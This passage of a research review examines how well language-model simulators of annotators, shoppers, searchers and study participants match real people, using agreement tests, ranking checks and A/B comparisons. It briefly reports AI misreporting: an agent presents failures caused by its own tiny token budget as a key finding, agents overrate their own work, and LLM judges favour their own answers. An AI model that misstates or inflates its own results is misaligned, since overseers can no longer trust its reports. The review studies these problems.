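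The first annotator prefers the short correct answer 75 times to 25. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the short correct answer a reward higher by ln(75/25) ≈ 1.1, so training pushes the assistant towards such answers. The second annotator prefers the long wrong answer 100 times to 0, so training pushes the assistant towards long wrong answers. Using 40,000 pairs instead of 400 would make the first annotator's reward model more accurate but would reinforce the mistake in the second's. This fits AlpacaFarm's results, where random mistakes did harm because 10,000 labels were too few to average them out.

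Real judges make systematic mistakes too, and these can get worse as the systems they judge improve. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. Human evaluators do the judging. The Center also built an automated judge and set its threshold so that its overall acceptance rate on four earlier models matched people's, at about 3%. On two newer models it was far too generous:

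| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The Center explains that judging this work requires opening the files in professional software, which current agents do badly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A judge has to open the model to notice the mismatch. The automated judge still ranked the systems well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, so it could track relative progress, but a client could not use it to determine how much of the work was acceptable.

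### Tests for replacing an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, object that researchers report agreement scores with no established standard for when a model may replace a person. Their test gives a yes-or-no answer and needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 items. The researcher sets one annotator aside, then counts, for each item, how many of the remaining annotators agree with that person and how many agree with the model. If the others chose A, A and B, the model chose A and the person set aside chose B, the model wins the item by two matches to one.

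Suppose the model wins 15 of 100 items, the person wins 20, and they tie on 65, which puts the person 5 points ahead. Because model labels cost much less, the test gives the model an allowance, which the researcher sets. With an allowance of 20 points, the test statistic is (0.05 − 0.20) / (0.592 / √100) ≈ −2.5, where 0.592 is the standard deviation of the differences across items. That is statistically significant, so the model counts as beating this person. The researcher repeats the comparison for every annotator, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of the annotators. A model can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces, which is defensible if readers of the result know this.

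Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. Their test requires the same people to label every item, but preference data often come from a large pool of people who each label a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two annotators. They draw three human labels for each item, calculate alpha, replace one label with the model's, and calculate alpha again. They repeat this on many random resamples of the items. By default, replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If people's alpha is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so alpha may fall by 0.06, to 0.34.

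Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when each combination used its best prompt. Results varied greatly by task. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but no model passed on the hate-speech data. One image dataset had known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the test accepted the right models. The test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

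Passing the test means less when people barely agree with each other, as is common with preferences. Alpha was 0.28 for one dataset of preferences between text answers, 0.12 for one on generated images and 0.01 for one on generated speech. Because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement, a model that guesses at random can pass once alpha falls below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which excludes most of their preference datasets.

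Neither test measures which kinds of answers the mistakes occur on. The two annotators from the example above, one who makes random mistakes and one who favors long wrong answers, would probably get similar results. If people also favor long wrong answers, the model's mistakes will count as agreement with them. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors the model shares with the human annotators.

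### Annotators for a group or a person

People also disagree because they want different things, so a simulated annotator can match the average while misjudging a minority. Omar and colleagues simulated a pool of annotators with a larger and a smaller group. They found that a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool.

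Omar and colleagues ran the test on DICES-350, a collection of conversations that people from 13 demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed when all the raters were pooled: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. When the test was run separately for each group, only Gemma passed in all 13. The other three failed for Latinx raters. A developer who looked only at the pooled result would have had no reason to prefer Gemma, a small open-weight model, to the other three.

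They also propose a stricter version, which rejects a model that makes the labels more consistent than people's. This version is better for preserving differences of opinion, but it would make little sense if the goal were only to find the most popular answer.

A simulated annotator is harder to validate when it imitates one person rather than a group. The group test needs at least three labels for each item from members of the group, and an individual normally gives one. Measuring the human ceiling would require that person to label the same items twice, as with imitating one person's conversations. Without that ceiling, 70% agreement could mean that the model misunderstands the person or that the person is inconsistent.

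### Models that favour their own output

Dubois and colleagues had already noticed that their simulated annotators favoured answers from the model they were built on. It is hard to tell from a simple count of their choices whether this is a bias, because a model that writes better answers than its rivals should pick its own.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a model's bias toward its own answers from real differences in quality by comparing equally good answers. Two language models scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it. Yang and colleagues measured how often each model picked its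 own answer from such pairs, then subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons between other models' answers. More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more biased.

This method relies on language models to judge which answers are equal in quality, and the two scorers' ratings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.66. When three experts grouped answers of similar quality, they agreed with the automatic classification on 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable for pairs chosen to be close, but some of the apparent bias could still reflect real differences in quality that the scorers missed.

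*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers another explanation for why judges favour their own answers, which is that many are simply unsure. A model that gets a maths problem wrong is also likely to have trouble recognising that its answer is wrong, and might pick a similar wrong answer from any other model. The study corrected for this by using models of matching ability as a baseline. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the correction removed nearly all of the average self-preference across 11 models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of the 11 still showed statistically significant self-preference. So the bias exists, but earlier measurements of it were probably too high.

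Using a judge from a different company is an obvious precaution, because a different model from the same company may not be enough. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested for judging text about images, and some favouritism within model families. Among models built on Alibaba's Qwen, judges favoured a related model in nine of 12 pairings. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, before deciding.

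Current models still miss serious mistakes in their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports Epoch AI's November 2026 test of six models on the research group's own tasks. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with so small a token budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge that missed the same mistake would have rated that work too highly, whoever had done it. The Center for AI Safety likewise found that agents working on freelance projects tended to overrate their own output, so it added a separate critic to review each one.

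For a developer who wants to train on the labels, it makes little difference whether the model prefers its own answers or fails to detect their faults. Either way, its mistakes consistently favour the same kind of answer, so collecting more labels from the same model won't cancel them out.

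## Recommender and search research: a simulated user should choose, and rank systems, as people do

Online shops and search engines record what they showed each visitor and what the visitor clicked or bought. Researchers can therefore check a simulated user against choices that people made for their own reasons, as well as against the opinions of paid annotators. They also usually want to know which of several systems, such as two ways of ordering the products on a page, will do better with people.

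### Replay and free-running sessions

There are two ways to compare a simulated user's choices with people's. In *replay*, researchers give the simulator the page a real shopper saw and the shopper's actions so far, and it predicts the next action. They then move on to the next recorded page, whatever the simulator predicted. In a *free-running* session, or rollout, the simulator's action determines the next page, and the session continues until the simulator leaves.

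Small errors in replay can become large ones in a free-running session. In *USERARENA*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) assembled 64,729 shopping sessions by 11,010 users of a large Asian e-commerce platform. Leaving the site makes up about 11% of the recorded actions. A simulator that predicted every other action perfectly but never left would be right about 89% of the time in replay, yet its free-running sessions would never end.

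A wrong click also affects later choices. If the simulator clicks on a handbag that the real shopper scrolled past, the handbag becomes part of the simulator's history, and its next choice may reflect an interest the shopper never had. Developers usually train simulators on real shoppers' histories, so the simulators aren't trained to continue from their own mistakes.

Conversely, a simulator that varies its choices at realistic rates may do badly in replay but still produce realistic sessions, as in the example of the misheard caller.

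### UserArena's five levels

Zhao and colleagues use both methods, and score simulators at five levels:

| Level | What it checks | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whether the simulator's output is an action that the site allows | Both |
| 1 | Whether its next action matches the shopper's | Replay |
| 2 | Whether its sessions are as long as real ones, and whether it does the same things after opening a product page | Free-running |
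| 3 | Whether each kind of shopper, such as frequent or rare buyers, behaves like its real counterpart | Free-running |
| 4 | Whether overall click rates, cart rates and final outcomes match | Free-running |

The paper compares eight existing simulators with its own, called OPTD. In training, OPTD writes a next action, and a second model corrects it word by word, using a summary of the shopper's interests across the whole session. All nine simulators ran on the same small language model (2 billion parameters). The table gives results for five of them on single sessions. A next action counts as correct only if the simulator also picks the right product, and scrolling is not counted.

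| Simulator | Next action correct | Error in average session length | Match within groups of shoppers (1 is best) | Divergence of final outcomes (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTD | 32.0% | 1.7 actions | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Customer-R1 | 31.1% | 2.9 actions | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| STA | 29.0% | 1.8 actions | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| SimUSER | 16.8% | 9.3 actions | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Agent4Rec | 12.2% | 6.1 actions | 0.74 | 0.42 |

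Customer-R1 predicted the next action almost as well as OPTD, but its sessions ended very differently from real ones. SimUSER predicted only about half as many actions correctly as Customer-R1, but the proportions of its sessions that ended in a purchase, a full cart or just browsing were much closer to people's. A developer who chose between Customer-R1 and SimUSER on next-action accuracy alone would pick the worse one for estimating sales. Without a human ceiling, we can't tell whether 32% accuracy is good.

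A match on one overall figure can also be a coincidence. In a second test, which linked several visits by the same person, a simulator called A/B Agent came closest to the real rate of adding clicked products to the cart. But it predicted fewer than 3% of next actions correctly, and over 40% of its outputs in free-running sessions weren't valid actions.

### Choices that nobody recorded

Shopping records, like recorded conversations, can't show how people would respond to something new. Suppose a shop has always listed a cheap raincoat first and an expensive one tenth, and visitors click the cheap one 8% of the time and the expensive one 1% of the time. They may prefer the lower price, or they may click whatever comes first. A simulated shopper based on either explanation can reproduce both rates exactly and pass every test on the shop's records. But if the shop swapped the two coats, the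 first simulated shopper would still click the cheap one more often, while the second would click the expensive one more often. Zerhoudi (2026) warns in *SimEval-IR* that interaction data carry the biases of the ranking policies that produced them, and that simulators tuned to such data may amplify those biases.

The shop can find out with a live A/B test, in which it shows each version to a different random group of visitors and compares the results. Zhao and colleagues had the results of one such test, which compared two ways of ranking products. They ran the same two ranking policies on 10,000 simulated users, half for each policy, and compared the difference in clicks per page view with the real difference:

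| Simulator | Simulated effect as a share of the real effect |
|---|---|
| OPTD | 71% |
| STA | 30% |
| Customer-R1 | 19% |
| Shop-R1 | 16% |
| AlignUSER | 2% |
| The small language model without further training | 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 158% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 215% |

For each percentage point of real change, OPTD predicted a change of 0.71 points and GPT-6 Luna predicted 2.15. OpenAI's two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, were too sensitive to the change in ranking, and the others weren't sensitive enough.

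All eight simulators got the direction right, but this is limited evidence, since a coin toss would get the direction of a single comparison right half the time. A simulated effect 0.4% the size of the real one is also hard to distinguish from no effect, and Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error. Measuring how often a simulator picks the better policy would require many A/B tests. OPTD also had an advantage because it learned from the platform's own shoppers.

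Such checks remain rare, according to Zhao and colleagues, even though researchers have been building language-model shoppers and viewers for several years. In *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (2023), Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced Agent4Rec, which has 1,000 simulated film viewers based on users in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The simulated viewers browse pages of recommendations, choose films to watch, rate them, decide when to leave, and then answer interview questions. The MovieLens ratings can show whether a simulated viewer likes the films that its real counterpart liked, but not whether that person would have gone on to a second page of recommendations.

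SimUSER similarly gives a language model a profile based on a person's history, and updates its preferences as it acts. The A/B comparison did not include SimUSER or Agent4Rec, but it did include AlignUSER, a later simulator from SimUSER's developers, which reproduced almost none of the real effect. The UserArena scores for SimUSER and Agent4Rec come from versions that Zhao and colleagues adapted to shopping and ran on the small model, so the original versions with a larger model might do better.

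### Customers who decide not to buy

The simulated customers in τ-bench and the crowdworkers who played the same roles were following instructions, so they couldn't lose interest as a real customer can. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) therefore used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a partner for their child. Of these, 793 ended in a payment.

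Chen's test is a form of replay. At three points in each of 374 conversations, a language model received the real conversation so far and the customer's profile, and wrote the customer's next message. Chen then used a second prompt to label both the real and the simulated message with one of five states, from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Chen cut off each buyer's conversation at the payment so later messages wouldn't reveal the outcome.

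Simulated customers were keener than real ones by 0.40 of a state on average for people who never bought, but only by 0.09 for people who did. This table shows the two states that changed most:

| State | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

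Simulators overstated how often buyers were considering a purchase by 13 percentage points, so Chen's conclusion that they reproduce buyers almost exactly is too generous. In one case, the real customer replied "Busy" and the simulated one asked "How much?"

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This reduced the overall bias from +0.24 to −0.04. But simulations of non-buyers were still slightly too keen (+0.10), and simulations of buyers had become too reluctant (−0.19). The gap between the groups hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29, which Chen takes as evidence that better instructions can't fix the problem.

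However, even a perfect simulator would show a gap of this kind. Suppose 100 customers have had the same conversation so far, and 50 of them will eventually buy. Of the buyers, 30 now ask about the price, as do 10 of the non-buyers. A perfect simulator would ask about the price 40% of the time, because nothing in the conversation reveals who will buy. It would look too keen next to the non-buyers, 20% of whom ask, and too reluctant next to the buyers, 60% of whom ask. The instructed simulator shows the same pattern, so it may be better than Chen suggests.

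The results that don't depend on who eventually bought are more convincing. Without the extra instruction, 75% of simulated customers were considering a purchase after a sales pitch, compared with 45% of real ones, so an agent trained with the simulator would learn to pitch too much. A simulator built on a different company's model had similar biases towards buyers and non-buyers.

The title still claims more than the experiment can show. Chen tested single messages and never let a simulated customer finish a conversation, so the study doesn't measure how many would have paid or left. Language models also assigned all the labels, and nobody checked them against human labels.

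### Putting systems in the right order

Developers choosing between two systems may not need a simulator to predict every choice, as long as it picks the right system. Zhang and Balog (2020), in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation*, put this as a formal condition. Let M(S, U) be the performance of system S with real users U, and let U* be the simulated users. For any two systems S₁ and S₂:

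if M(S₁, U) < M(S₂, U), then M(S₁, U*) < M(S₂, U*).

In other words, if the first system does worse than the second with people, it must also do worse with simulated users. A simulator that meets this condition for every pair of systems has a Kendall's τ of 1. Bernard and Balog (2024) object in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* that the condition ignores absolute differences in scores.

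Zhang and Balog tested it on three film-recommendation chatbots, A, B and C. The simplest of their simulated users, QRFA-Single, followed a general model of how people search for information in conversation. CIR6-Single followed a model designed for recommendation. CIR6-PKG also had consistent tastes, based on a MovieLens user's ratings, and stopped once it found a film it liked. The success rate here is the share of turns in which the chatbot responded appropriately:

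| Users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 83.3% | 86.4% | 72.7% |
| QRFA-Single | 77.4% | 83.6% | 71.8% |
| CIR6-Single | 80.7% | 82.2% | 71.2% |
| CIR6-PKG | 87.0% | 84.7% | 78.4% |

CIR6-PKG was the only simulator that ranked the systems in the wrong order, although crowdworkers mistook it for a real person more often than the others. The mistake may not mean much, because A and B were only three points apart when real people used them, and the results came from just 100 conversations for two of the chatbots and 25 for the third. With only three systems to rank, a simulator that guessed at random would also get the order right one time in six.

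The order also depends on the measure. Zhang and Balog calculated a second score, which rewards a chatbot for the functions it supports and deducts a point for each turn the user has to take. On this score, A ranked first, B second and C third, both with real people and with all three simulators. A developer therefore has to choose a measure before testing whether a simulator ranks systems as people do.

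### Testers with a known order

Checking directly whether a simulated user ranks systems as people do requires people to try every system, which simulated users are meant to make unnecessary. *An Exploration of Tester-based Evaluation of User Simulators* (Labhishetty and Zhai, 2021) proposed instead using a *tester*, a set of systems whose order researchers already know. The easiest way to make one is to pair a working system with a damaged copy. A simulated user passes this tester if it gets better results from the intact system.

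For example, suppose a researcher makes three damaged copies of a film search engine and has three simulated users, P, Q and R, try each copy and the original:

| What the damaged copy does | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the first word of each query | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Shuffles its results | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Forgets earlier queries in the session | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Each simulator passes two testers out of three. But a tester can be unreliable too, for instance if the damage makes no difference to the queries in use. *RATE* (Labhishetty and Zhai, 2022) therefore estimates the reliability of simulators and testers together. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* explains that, in this method, a simulator is reliable if it passes reliable testers, and a tester is reliable if reliable simulators pass it.

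A simplified calculation shows how this breaks the tie. The three testers start with weights of 3, 2 and 1, the number of simulators that passed each. P and R then score 5 out of 6, and Q scores 4 out of 6. Each tester's new weight is the sum of the scores of the simulators that passed it, which gives 14, 10 and 4. With these weights, P and R score 24 out of 28, or 86%, and Q 18 out of 28, or 64%.

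This procedure needs no human data, but it assumes that the majority is right. If P and R both ignore what happened earlier in a session, the third tester reveals a real flaw in them, but the calculation gives that tester less weight as a result.

Sun, Guo and colleagues applied testers to dialogue in *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022). Their simulator, MetaSim, decides how to respond by looking up similar past conversations, a process they compare to a person reasoning by analogy. For each tester, they took one booking system and made two weaker versions. In the first tester, the intact system kept 15 sentences of the conversation in memory, and the weaker versions kept three and one. In the second, the weaker versions used 40% and 10% of the keywords when searching for a hotel or restaurant. In the third, the weaker versions had learned from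 10% and 1% of the training dialogues.

A simulated user tried all three versions with the same goal and rated each one. The table shows how often the ratings put all three in the expected order. Guessing would get the order right about 17% of the time.

| What the weaker versions lacked | Older rule-based simulator | MetaSim | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the conversation | 16.9% | 33.2% | 43.6% |
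| Search keywords | 17.3% | 40.1% | 40.5% |
| Training data | 19.5% | 35.2% | 42.5% |

The rule-based simulator did little better than guessing. MetaSim came close to people on one tester, but even people got the full order right less than half the time, because one conversation with each version is not much evidence. Averaging across conversations helps. In the memory tester, people's mean satisfaction with the versions was 3.54, 3.07 and 2.32 out of 5, in the expected order. In the keyword tester, the two weaker versions scored 3.26 and 3.24 even though one completed the task almost twice as often as the other, so versions that differ clearly in task success may barely differ in satisfaction.

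On two other sets of dialogues, one about films and one about online orders, MetaSim ranked the versions correctly only 17% to 21% of the time. Sun and colleagues didn't test people on these dialogues, so it is unclear whether MetaSim failed or the versions were too similar to tell apart.

### Close rivals and conversational search

Damaged copies are usually much worse than the original, but developers often have to choose between two good versions. Recent work on search shows how much this difference matters. Search researchers have long used relevance judgments in place of user studies. Assessors for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mark which passages answer a question, and a metric called nDCG scores a search system from 0 to 1 on how near the top it ranks those passages.

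Zerhoudi built ten systems by mixing true relevance with different amounts of random noise, which made some far better than others. Three simulated searchers that used relevance ranked the systems much as the relevance judgments did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.78 or more on four datasets. A fourth, which clicked on results by position and ignored relevance, scored between −0.11 and 0.20. Comparing systems that differ this much can identify a searcher that ignores relevance, but it is an easy test to pass.

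Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, also tested close rivals. A language model playing the user rated the top five passages from each of 12 search systems, and the researchers compared its order with the one based on NIST's judgments. The last column converts τ into the approximate number of pairs in the wrong order:

| Test conversations | Systems | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order |
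|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | All 12 | 0.66 | 11 of 66 |
| 2023 | Six closest in quality | 0.33 | 5 of 15 |
| 2024 | All 12 | 0.91 | 3 of 66 |
| 2024 | Six closest in quality | 0.87 | 1 of 15 |
| 2025 | All 12 | 0.91 | 3 of 66 |

The order of the six closest systems was not significantly better than chance on the 2023 conversations, but it was nearly perfect on the 2024 conversations. So, as in AlpacaFarm, testing on a wide range of systems can make a simulator look better than it is, and success on one dataset may not carry over to another. A tester would be more useful if its systems differed by about as much as the ones a developer has to choose between.

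These results are also stronger evidence about judging passages than about simulating users, because removing the description of the user's background and interests did not reduce the agreement. When Zerhoudi and colleagues added two systems they hadn't built, AutoSim ranked one of them tenth out of 14, while NIST's judgments ranked it third.

The simulated user's own queries were a bigger problem. A role-playing simulator averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for people. On the 2024 conversations, people's messages had an average nDCG of only 0.016 when used as queries for a keyword search engine, and the simulator's scored 0.136 higher. On turns where a person's message retrieved nothing relevant, the simulator's query retrieved something relevant 57% of the time. People often leave out what the conversation has already established, and a keyword search can't fill that in.

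Telling the simulator to be brief reduced the overestimate only to 0.087. A simulator fine-tuned on people's messages reduced it to 0.014, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If a developer required an nDCG of at least 0.05 before releasing this search engine, the engine would fail when tested with people or with the fine-tuned simulator but pass easily with the role-playing one.

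The size of this error depends on the data, as none of the simulators had a detectable bias on the easier 2023 conversations. The organisers wrote the human messages for the test rather than taking them from the logs of a working search engine.

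## Human–computer interaction research: how far simulated participants can replace people

Human–computer interaction researchers study how people use technology, often by watching volunteers try a product and then asking them about it. These studies aim to find out what the volunteers experienced. If a shopper says she stopped trusting a shopping assistant's recommendations, no purchase record or correct label can show whether a simulated shopper should have said the same. Researchers in the field therefore argue less about which agreement measure to use than about when it is acceptable to leave people out.

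### Why researchers want simulated participants

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviews 16 proposals for replacing human participants (13 papers and three commercial products) before arguing against the practice. It classes ten of the proposals as in favour, five as mixed and one as critical. Fourteen mention speed or scale, eight mention cost, eight mention the possibility of including groups of people that studies often miss, and six mention protecting participants from harm. Protection from harm is the hardest argument to dismiss. One of those six proposals gives the example of experiments on what to say to a suicidal person, which would be unethical to run on real people.

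Hämäläinen, Tavast and Kunnari reported an early test in this field in 2023. According to Agnew and colleagues, the three researchers rewrote the materials from an earlier user study as prompts for a language model, then analysed its answers as they would have participants' answers. They thought the crucial question was when low cost and high speed make up for lower quality. To answer it, researchers need to know how much quality they lose, and they can't judge that from the plausibility of the answers alone.

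### Simulating 1,052 particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tested how closely a language model could simulate specific people. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, on subjects ranging from their childhood to their views on race and policing. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes), took a personality test, played five games for money and took part in five experiments. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave the model the interview transcript and asked it to answer as that person would.

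Participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, because people don't always repeat their answers. *Normalised accuracy* allows for this by dividing the simulation's agreement with a person's first answers by the person's own agreement with them on the retest. Suppose a participant answers 150 questions and gives the same answer to 120 of them (80%) two weeks later. If the simulation matches 105 of her first answers (70%), its normalised accuracy is 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875.

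In the 2024 version, which used GPT-4o, simulations matched 68.85% of survey answers and participants repeated 81.25% of them, for a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Park and colleagues revised the paper in late 2026 and ran the simulations again with Claude Opus 5.5. They also left out 27 survey questions that the interview had covered almost directly. These are the new results:

| Information given to the model | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
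|---|---|---|
| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.88 |
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | 1 |

The normalised figures are less impressive than they look, because giving every participant the most common answer in the sample would match 59.3% of answers, about three quarters of the retest figure. A score of 0.77 is therefore barely better than this baseline, which uses no information about the individual. The retest is 20.2 points above the baseline and the interview simulation is 10.1 points above it, so the interview closes about half the gap between the baseline and the retest. The interview and survey answers together close about two thirds.

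A person's retest isn't a strict limit on a simulation's score either, because a simulation can score higher by never varying, like the simulated caller who always corrected the city. If someone has an 80% chance of agreeing with a statement each day, her answers on two days will match 68% of the time. A simulation that always agrees will match her 80% of the time, and dividing 80% by 68% gives a normalised accuracy of 1.18. Averaging such ratios across people can also mislead. On the personality test, the simulations with both kinds of information had an average normalised score of 1.00, although their correlation with participants' answers was 0.86 and the participants' own retest correlation was 0.95. The revised paper sensibly reports the raw scores beside the retest in its main text and puts the ratios in the supplement.

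The interviews did not help predict how people played the games, where their choices could affect a real bonus payment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview simulations were off by 0.28 on average, the same error as predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 on the retest.

The experiments matter most for developers who want to compare two designs. Researchers often express the effect of a treatment as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. Even the simulations given both the interview and survey answers overestimated *d* by a median factor of 4.9. Their effect sizes had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones across only five experiments, and a correlation can be high even when the effects are inflated.

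Someone who used these simulations to choose a sample size would recruit far too few people. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16/d² participants, where d is the effect size. For a real effect of 0.4, that is 100 per group. If the simulation inflates the effect to 1.96, the same rule gives about four.

Part of the inflation comes from simulated participants being too alike. In one experiment, on how power affects trust, the real effect was a modest 0.33. When the model had only demographic information, all 513 simulated participants in one condition chose a particular option, and only one of 539 in the other condition did. (A simulated experiment can have a further problem if changing the treatment also changes the kind of person the model plays.)

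Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour. Still, the revised paper states that its results do not establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones.

### Simulated usability tests

In a usability test, researchers give people a task on a website and watch where they get stuck. *UXAgent* (2025) proposes running simulated sessions first, so that researchers can fix problems in a study's design before recruiting anyone. The system generates thousands of user profiles and has a language model use the website as each one. Researchers can then replay a session or interview the simulated user about it. Five user-experience researchers tried the system for a second paper, also called *UXAgent* (2025). They praised its originality but worried about the future use of language models in such studies. Their opinions can't show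 whether simulated users get stuck where real ones do.

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated users with real people more directly. Forty people each used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete two shopping tasks, such as finding a monitor within a budget. The researchers then built a simulated double of each person from information such as their personality scores and shopping habits, and gave it the same tasks. Bhatia (2026) describes the results in *What 40 real shoppers and their AI doubles revealed*, written for Prolific, the company that recruited the shoppers. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it benefits from the conclusion that they are still necessary.

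| Average per session | People | Simulated doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the first message | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Recommended products clicked | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Related follow-up questions | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The simulated doubles began with a short, exact request and then worked through the options methodically. People were vaguer at first. They also clicked things by mistake and looked at products that were over budget, and no double did either.

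Two of the headline figures are hard to interpret. The doubles matched people's decisions on whether to buy with an F-measure of 0.9, but if 82% of the shoppers bought something, a double that always bought would also score 0.9. Only 1.3% of the doubles chose the same product as their human counterpart, but Amazon sells many monitors, and the same person might choose a different one a week later. A retest like Park and colleagues' would have shown how often people change their choice.

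The differences in what people and doubles said afterwards are more informative. One shopper was annoyed that Rufus had mistaken their gender and kept recommending menswear for a wedding. Others suspected that its recommendations were really advertising. The doubles reported no frustration and praised Rufus for being efficient and well organised, so a company relying on them would not have learned about the gender mistake. But people were significantly more satisfied than the doubles with the products they had chosen.

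Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, therefore recommends using simulated shoppers early, to find obvious faults, and real people once a version is nearly ready. He estimates that a simulated study takes three to five days, compared with two to three months for a conventional one.

### Speaking for a group

Using simulated participants to include more kinds of people is difficult because a model may know a group mainly from what people outside it have written. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 human participants and four language models from 2023, including GPT-4.

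The study covered 16 identities, such as Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. Wang and colleagues asked members of each group to answer questions as themselves, and asked outsiders and the models to answer as a member would. They then used six measures of similarity to see whether each model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

The table shows how often the models were significantly closer to the imitations for three of the identities. Each of the four models has six comparisons per question.

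| Identity | "What is it like to be…?" | Two political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

The six measures use the same answers, so these comparisons aren't independent, but the pattern is much too strong to be chance. The answers can also be absurd. When GPT-4 answered as a person with impaired vision, it began its opinion on immigration by mentioning "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

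Wang and colleagues found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to reword something positively. That is somewhat reassuring for simulated annotators, but three models failed for Latinx raters in a later test by Omar and colleagues, so group differences can matter in annotation too. There is a similar concern about users' dialect and country in tests of agents.

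The models also made groups of people look more uniform than they are. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible categories of opinion. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's wording more random, didn't solve this, because GPT-4 started writing nonsense before its answers became as varied in opinion as people's.

Wang and colleagues expected these problems to persist as long as developers train models to predict online text, because that training favours likely answers and rarely links a text to its author's identity. Park and colleagues' revision suggests that this prediction was partly right. When Claude Opus 5.5 had only demographic information, the spread of its survey answers was 70% of the spread among real people. GPT-4o showed little of this narrowing, so newer models don't automatically do better. When Claude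 Opus 5.5 had the interviews and survey answers, the spread rose to 87%, which suggests that researchers can reduce the problem by giving the model more information about each person.

The 2024 version reported that interviews reduced differences in the simulations' accuracy between racial groups, but in the revision, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups was larger with interviews (3.6 percentage points) than with demographic information alone (1.8). Some of this gap may reflect the participants rather than the model, because their consistency on the retest also differed by 3.7 points between groups.

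### Needs that nobody has recorded

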